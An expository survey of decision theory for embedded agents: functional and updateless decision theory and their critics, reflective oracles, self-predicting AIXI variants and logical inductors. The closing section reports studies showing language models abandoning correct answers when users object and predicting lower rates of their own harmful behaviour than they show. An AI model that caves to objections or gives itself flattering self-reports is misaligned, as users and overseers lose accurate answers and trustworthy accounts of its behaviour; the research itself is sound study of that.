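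The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He starts from proofs by contradiction. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime accept everything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the function does not return "two boxes", then supposing that it does is also supposing a mathematical falsehood. By this standard, if it had returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

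Schwarz also doubts that the agent would still have coherent probabilities, because it presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. His third worry is that supposing a different output here might also change the function's outputs in other problems. If so, the agent might choose an act because of the benefits of another act in an unrelated situation.

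Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people handle impossible suppositions fairly well. Mathematicians can work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This shows that we can reason about mathematics we are unsure of, but an agent may have already proved what it will do, and would then have to reason about suppositions it knows are false. In a closer example from Soares and Fallenstein, it seems right that if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This would still seem right after somebody proved that some of these problems are not easy to solve.

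An agent might try to avoid counterpossibles by asking what would happen if it used a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares show that this does not help in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has forecast the function the agent actually uses, so the agent must still imagine a predictor that expects that function to behave differently.

### The logical graph and where it fails

Soares and Fallenstein had already tried to use graphs to give counterpossibles a definite meaning. For a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program A(), they draw a node for the output of A() with an arrow to each player's action. With the payoffs used above, setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and get 10 each, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and get 1 each. Given a suitable graph and a way of updating it, the agent only needs to try each action in the graph and choose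 the one with the best result.

The first difficulty is building the graph. The agent must recognise its own algorithm inside a physical world, where it may be written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It must also recognise programs that are related to its own but aren't exact copies. Suppose the opponent does what A() does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the right graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. That graph needs nodes for both A() and the random source, each connected to the opponent, and a search for perfect copies would find neither connection.

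Updating the graph is even harder, because there is no accepted account of which mathematical facts change along with the supposed output of A() and which stay fixed. A program that explicitly runs A() must obviously change when the output of A() does. The effect is much less clear for a program that never mentions A() but computes the same answer in a different way, or for an opponent who relies on a rough model of the agent.

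The formula for functional decision theory takes the graph G as given, so it does not solve this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Proof-based agents need no graph, but they risk acting on spurious proofs.

### From acts to policies

Causal and evidential agents use an observation to rule out possibilities, then compare acts in those that remain. The functional agent keeps all the possibilities in the calculation and uses the observation only to select the node that represents its function's output on that observation.

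This matters if both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and the agent sees the million there. The other two theories recommend taking both boxes. A functional agent that would take both on seeing the large box empty calculates that it can expect $990,010 if its output on seeing the box full is "one box", and $11,000 if its output is "two boxes". It therefore takes only the large box and leaves behind $1,000 that it can see.

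An agent may need to choose a whole policy, which assigns an output to every possible observation, rather than choose the output for one observation at a time. Suppose two copies of a program sit in separate rooms, one with a red lamp and one with a green lamp, and win a prize only if one presses the left button and the other the right. A program that evaluates only its response to red has to guess its response to green, and if it breaks every tie with "left", both copies lose. A program that compares whole policies selects one of the two that assign different buttons to the two colors. Since the copies run the same code, both select the same policy and win. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version of functional decision theory that chooses policies.

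*Updateless* choice combines these ideas. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it observed.

Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging* is the standard test. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent knows all this and learns that the coin has landed tails.

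| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent pays. Causal and evidential agents refuse unless they were bound to pay before the toss, because paying now loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

### Paying for nothing

The obvious objection is that the updateless agent gets nothing for its $100. The coin has landed, the game will not be repeated, and the agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way.

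Yudkowsky and Soares answer such objections by arguing that even a causal agent would bind itself to the better policy beforehand if it could, and that an agent which predictably acts as if bound has no need to do so. An evidential agent facing the transparent boxes would even pay for a blindfold, which seems odd for a rational agent. But even if a commitment would have been worth making, it does not follow that someone who never made it should act as if they had.

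The philosopher William MacAskill presses the objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case called Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn the agent to death, while taking Right, which is empty, costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If it had predicted Left, it would have left that box empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a prediction again.

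Functional decision theory recommends Left. If the agent's function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that an agent that knows exactly what will happen under each option should take the better one, which here is Right.

In the comments on the critique, Demski replies that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, a policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time and burns the agent once in 10²⁴ cases, so it is better unless death by fire is worse than losing about $10²⁶. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a good bet after losing it. If the predictor were infallible, an agent that takes Left could never encounter the bomb. This is the idea behind the title of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017).

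The comparison with a bet is only partly fair, since a gambler who has lost must pay, while the agent in front of the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. Wei Dai concedes that because updateless decision theory assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, it cannot represent someone who cares only about "me, here" and not about their copies. People plausibly have such values. Dai thinks this limitation matters for advice to humans, but sees no reason to build an AI with those values.

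MacAskill also finds it strange to rely on the prior at all, since someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found they prefer hummus should surely choose hummus. Demski answers that updateless reasoning leads to the same choice, because it evaluates policies rather than individual actions, and even before tasting either sandwich, the best policy is "take whichever I turn out to like".

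The agent has to decide how early a prior to use. Before it knew anything about the coin-tosser, it might have thought it just as likely to meet a predictor who pays $10,000 to agents that would *refuse* to pay on tails. The two possibilities would then cancel out, and the case for paying would disappear.

### When do two processes compute the same function?

The functional agent changes its prediction of another system only if that system depends on the same function, and MacAskill argues that most predictors do not. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. The predictor does not run anything like the agent's algorithm, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. Such cases are much easier to arrange than simulations, because with these payoffs one-boxing is better on the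 evidential calculation whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Demski is willing to accept that answer. He thinks a correlation with nationality may not justify taking one box, even if a simulation does. He adds that some dependence may remain. If 10% of Scots read a fairy tale in childhood that shaped how they reason about boxes, supposing a different output for one of them may mean supposing it for all of them. MacAskill thinks the theory loses much of its appeal if it implies taking both boxes here, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

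MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that starts with a simple physical cause, such as a gene that influences both the choice and the contents of the box, and ends with a sophisticated predictor. Somewhere along the series, a tiny change must flip the theory's recommendation. Demski replies that every theory that picks the best option has such flips, whenever one option slightly overtakes another. This reply is convincing if dependence comes in degrees, because the flip then happens where the options are almost equally good. But MacAskill's objection stands if a process either computes the agent's function or does not, because the value of one-boxing then jumps along with the recommendation.

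His most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same function in different notation if it means "positive".

This example is a weaker objection than it seems. Under either reading, anyone who sees one display can work out the other, and if the sum had a different answer, both displays would change. The agent needs only that connection, so it doesn't have to settle whether the functions are "the same". Another of MacAskill's examples is more troubling. Most accounts of physical computation allow so many ways of matching physical states to steps of a program that some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm.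 Whenever the agent considered a different act, it would then have to suppose that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out, but nobody has supplied one. He expects that we need one anyway, for example to say which computations involve suffering.

### What it means for a theory to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory mainly by claiming that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we make the comparison. Consider someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. People who follow this policy may do better over a lifetime, but among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do better.

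He also describes a case in which followers of the theory suffer. A man would be miserable if he had children, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant staying childless, the man might never have been born, so under the theory he should have children. A causal decision theorist with the same father would stay childless and be happier. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority only for problems where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour, and they could exclude this one because part of the outcome depends on the father. But problems with twins and simulations also involve somebody else's computation, so they would need to state the exclusion carefully.

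Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists on both sides declare a theory best without defining a measure of performance. He measures performance by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow one theory, as education might, and asking how people then fare. By this measure, and under certain assumptions, the best theory is a new one of his, in which agents maximise their own estimate of what each act would bring *them* in particular. Other measures would favour other theories. Demski's measure is also clear, since an updateless agent by definition has the policy that scores best on its own prior, but this will persuade only people who already accept the prior as the standard.

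MacAskill would keep causal decision theory for evaluating acts and apply the same causal test separately to characters. It can then be right to be someone who cooperates but wrong to cooperate on a particular occasion. Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about, which requires no new decision theory. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and so will her twin.

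### Is the link logical or causal?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the connection between agent and predictor and treat causal dependence as a special case. Two calculators on Earth may agree because they share a history, but two built by separate civilisations at opposite ends of the universe would also agree, and only arithmetic would explain that. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) blurs the distinction between subjunctive and causal dependence by placing the decision function inside a causal model as the sole cause of the act.

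We distinguished the two kinds of self-reference earlier by asking whether we can coherently describe a mismatch. A function's output cannot differ from itself, so the link is logical at the level of the function. However, the two machines that compute the function can disagree if one has a fault, and a causal history explains why the predictor's machine computes the agent's function. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the top node is therefore mathematical, and its arrows describe how reliably physical systems compute the function.

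In some versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent needs to consider only the causal effects of its policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a simulated predictor reads a learning agent's policy, which includes the probability p that the agent takes one box. A predictor with accuracy α then forecasts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy exists before the forecast and influences it, so an agent that chooses policies can treat the forecast as a consequence of the policy it chooses. With the rewards in that experiment, one-boxing was best whenever α was above 0.55.

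In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. A realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns among people, and we should take both boxes against such a predictor. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as some theories of mind imply, the person cannot tell whether they are the simulation. If they are, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 and an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000, so causal decision theory recommends it, provided that the simulated person cares what the real one receives.

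Neal thus takes one box when the prediction comes from a simulation and two when it comes from a statistical forecast. Demski accepts the same pattern for functional decision theory, but Neal reaches it without counterpossibles. His argument is about human beings, however, and is harder to extend to programs. A FairBot predicts its opponent by finding a proof about the opponent's code, without running it, so there is no simulated copy that the opponent might be. The opponent's present choice is linked to the FairBot's search only logically, not causally.

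## Agents that assign probabilities to their own actions

Functional decision theory assumes that somebody can predict the agent. If two agents try to predict each other, it may be impossible for both to be right. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs, and each knows what the other will show. If the first shows heads, the second shows tails, but then the first should have shown tails too. All four combinations fail this way, just as both possible outputs of contrary() did.

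Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomise. In matching pennies, if each player shows heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing. But this approach treats players as special objects, separate from the computable world around them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) derives the same answer using ordinary programs that can consult an unusual oracle.

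### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but not programs that consult it. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that have access to the same oracle and can also toss coins. Each question names a fraction p and a program M, which must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The oracle obeys three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
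- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

The third rule makes room for a program that defies its own forecast:

```
define oracle_contrary():
    ask the oracle whether oracle_contrary() outputs 1 with probability above 1/2
    if the oracle answers 1, return 0
    otherwise, return 1
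```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q = 1/2. The oracle answers at random, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

The program cannot make the oracle's answer false, because an answer of 1 means only that the probability is at least 1/2, which is true.

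The rules do not always determine a single result. If the program returns the oracle's answer instead of the opposite, it may output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and a reflective oracle exists for each case. Similarly, choose() could return either bill.

### Why such an oracle exists

A public forecast may have no fixed point if people's reaction to it jumps at some value, and the oracle's answer has such a jump, from 0 to 1 at p. The third rule fills the gap by allowing every probability in between. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers this situation, in which a map assigns a set of points to each point. If the space is compact and convex, each set is non-empty and convex, and the map's graph includes its limit points, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it.

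Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem as follows.

1. A candidate consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question about M and p. The number eval(M) is the supposed probability that M outputs 1.
2. The map assigns to each candidate a set of permitted revisions. The revised query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. It can be anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
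3. The revised eval(M) depends on M's first step. If M halts at once, it is M's output. If M makes an ordinary calculation, it is the old eval of the program's next state. If M tosses a coin or asks the oracle, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the coin's probabilities or by query.
4. The conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold, so some candidate is a permitted revision of itself. Its query list describes a reflective oracle, and its eval list is correct for every program that halts.

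This proof doesn't give a way to find the oracle. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *computable in the limit*. For each question, an ordinary program can produce an endless series of estimates that approaches the oracle's probability of answering 1, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. The halting problem is computable in the same sense. We can guess that a program runs forever and change the guess if it stops, so the guess is eventually right, though we may never know it. Not every reflective oracle has this property, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

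### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether an auxiliary program E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, where E outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes the action the oracle returns. Suppose action 1 is taking the $10, with utility 1, and action 0 is taking the $5, with utility 0.5. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.75, and the agent takes the $10.

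In matching pennies, let r and s be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and count heads as action 1. The first player wins with probability s by showing heads and 1 − s by showing tails, so its program E outputs 1 with probability s. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

1. If s is above 1/2, the first player always shows heads. The second then always shows tails, so s = 0, a contradiction.
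2. If s is below 1/2, the first player always shows tails. The second then always shows heads, so s = 1, a contradiction.
3. So s = 1/2. If r were not 1/2, the second player would always show the same side, so r = 1/2 too.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play, and that equilibrium may be bad for all of them.

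The agents avoid spurious proofs because they do not search for proofs. But Fallenstein and colleagues give them a program that describes what each action would cause, whereas the proof-based agents had to work this out. The agents also follow causal decision theory, so they defect against their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Probability in place of truth

In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász describe a partial way round Tarski's theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the function that assigns probabilities to its own sentences, and that function can be almost entirely right about itself. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* discusses the condition that makes this precise, the *reflection principle*. For all fractions a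 and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⟨φ⟩ < b) = 1

If the function assigns φ a probability of 0.7, for example, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The same holds for any narrower range around 0.7, but the function need not assign probability 1 to its being exactly 0.7.

A version of the liar paradox shows why the principle does not extend to exact values. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence G is equivalent to "P⟨G⟩ < 1", the claim that G's probability is below 1.

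1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the reflection principle, the function is certain that P⟨G⟩ < 1, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. So P(G) = 1.
3. Since G is equivalent to "P⟨G⟩ < 1", the function is certain that G's probability is below 1, which is false.

No contradiction follows, because the function also assigns probability 1 to the claim that the probability is above 0.999, and does the same for every other fraction less than 1. The function is wrong about itself, but its error is smaller than every positive fraction. This does not refute Tarski's theorem, because a truth predicate would have to be exactly right.

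The reflection principle is a statement about the function, made from outside the language. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the function cannot assign positive probability to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated inside the language. This limit on self-trust resembles the Löbian obstacle, where an agent could not prove that its own proofs were sound.

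*How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's construction for truth to probability. Some self-referential sentences get a range of probabilities rather than a single one, just as the liar sentence has no truth value in Kripke's construction.

### Learning to predict other learners

The players in matching pennies could read each other's code. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer instead studied players who have only beliefs about each other's strategies and update them while playing a game repeatedly. They proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

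The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies does not meet this condition, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. A small set can meet it, such as the set of strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperate until a chosen round or until either player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set.

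Wyeth and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every computable strategy. If a program might never halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some action. Programs with the oracle can compute a suitable mixture of the whole set and find a best response to it, so the best response is also in the set.

If the players know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. If they do not, they can use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, acting for a while as if it were true, and then drawing again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, in any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1. Some of these strategies are computable in the limit.

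Earlier results had seemed to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs in matching pennies, the players are almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Because they then do not randomise, they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their set of games is countable, which excludes arbitrary perturbations, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is valid, but it makes the result depend on an exact balance that real players have no obvious way to reach.

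All the players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own policy

Agents in the same framework can also be uncertain about themselves. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent, begins with a mixture of computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight. It then plans the actions with the highest expected reward. It does not predict its own actions.

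Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. It adds a second mixture, over policies that the agent itself might be following. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later actions will follow this second mixture. It never plans more than one step ahead because it predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Levi and Spohn would forbid such predictions during deliberation.

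Suppose one door leads to $4, and another leads to a room with a button that pays $10. If Self-AIXI gives itself a 30% chance of pressing the button, it values the room at $3 and takes the $4. It would have pressed the button if it had entered the room, but if it never goes in, it may never correct the 30% estimate.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. One gap was that it assumed Self-AIXI's actual policy is in its second mixture, although Catt and colleagues had not constructed any set of policies for which this is true. Reflective oracles provide such a set. But the argument also depends on a condition about situations that the agent's policy would not lead to, and nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

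A more direct approach uses a single mixture for the entire history of actions, observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent *joint AIXI* and test it on an environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the mixture never reliably learns this rule. Part of its probability belongs to programs that stop producing output. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment. Whether this extends to random environments is an open question. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

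Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also have the agent predict its actions and observations together, but use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth. The agent treats its own action as evidence about similar agents, as evidential decision theory recommends, and therefore cooperates with its copy. They prove that a preference for simple hypotheses leads the agent to expect such similarity, since a universe where several agents run related programs takes less text to describe than one where the programs have nothing in common.

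They also prove that, given a grain of truth, each agent's policy eventually becomes nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. All these results concern agents with unlimited computing power.

### Logical inductors and untried actions

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. An ordinary computer can run it, though very slowly. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

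Under this condition, the inductor knows its own beliefs well. If today's price of a sentence is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it is. If the price is very close to 0.6 or 0.7, the inductor may remain unsure, which is similar to the limit on self-describing probability. Suppose each day has a sentence that reads "today's price of this sentence is below 1/2". If the prices stayed well below 1/2, the sentences would be true and traders could profit by buying tickets, and if the prices stayed well above 1/2, they could profit by selling. The prices therefore approach 1/2.

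An agent could use these probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. This works badly for actions it almost never takes. Suppose the inductor gives a probability of one in a million to taking the $10 bill, and nearly all of that millionth to taking it and getting nothing. The expected value of taking the $10 is then close to zero, so the agent takes the $5. The mistake in the price is only about a millionth of a dollar, so traders have almost no reason to correct it. If the agent never takes the $10, traders also never get to test a bet about what it would bring.

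If the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved, a proof that taking the $10 yields 10 corrects the estimate. But the agent needs an inductor mainly for problems where such proofs are too hard to find. Another remedy is a milder chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold. The agent then collects evidence about every action, but only from occasions when the rule forced it to act. If the environment treats these occasions differently, as the troll did when it punished random crossings, the evidence is misleading about deliberate choices.

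### How well language models predict themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well language models predict their own behaviour, using nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations from six laboratories, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In one set, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

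High correlations alone would not show self-knowledge, because a model might just know how AI systems usually behave. So the researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

| What the model was given | Correlation, asked about itself | Correlation, asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

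Asking the models about themselves gave no advantage. When the models had the exact questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. A separate model also made better use of a record of a model's past behaviour (correlation 0.28) than the model itself did (0.19). Larger models were no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, naming the model as the subject lowered the predicted rate by about 15 percentage points.

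The models behaved differently from one another in some of the tests, so there was model-specific behavior to predict. But the differences were largest in long tasks, where the models were given only the opening situation, so poor forecasts there may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction.

Models do better at predicting their next few words. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which word they would write at a given position in an answer, without letting them write the answer first. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Over the whole benchmark of four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. This may not require special access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an objection to earlier experiments of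 this kind, which is that models are better at predicting whichever models resemble them, and every model resembles itself most.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This sometimes improved the models' forecasts of that behaviour, but the improvement did not extend broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their forecasts partly described their behaviour before training.
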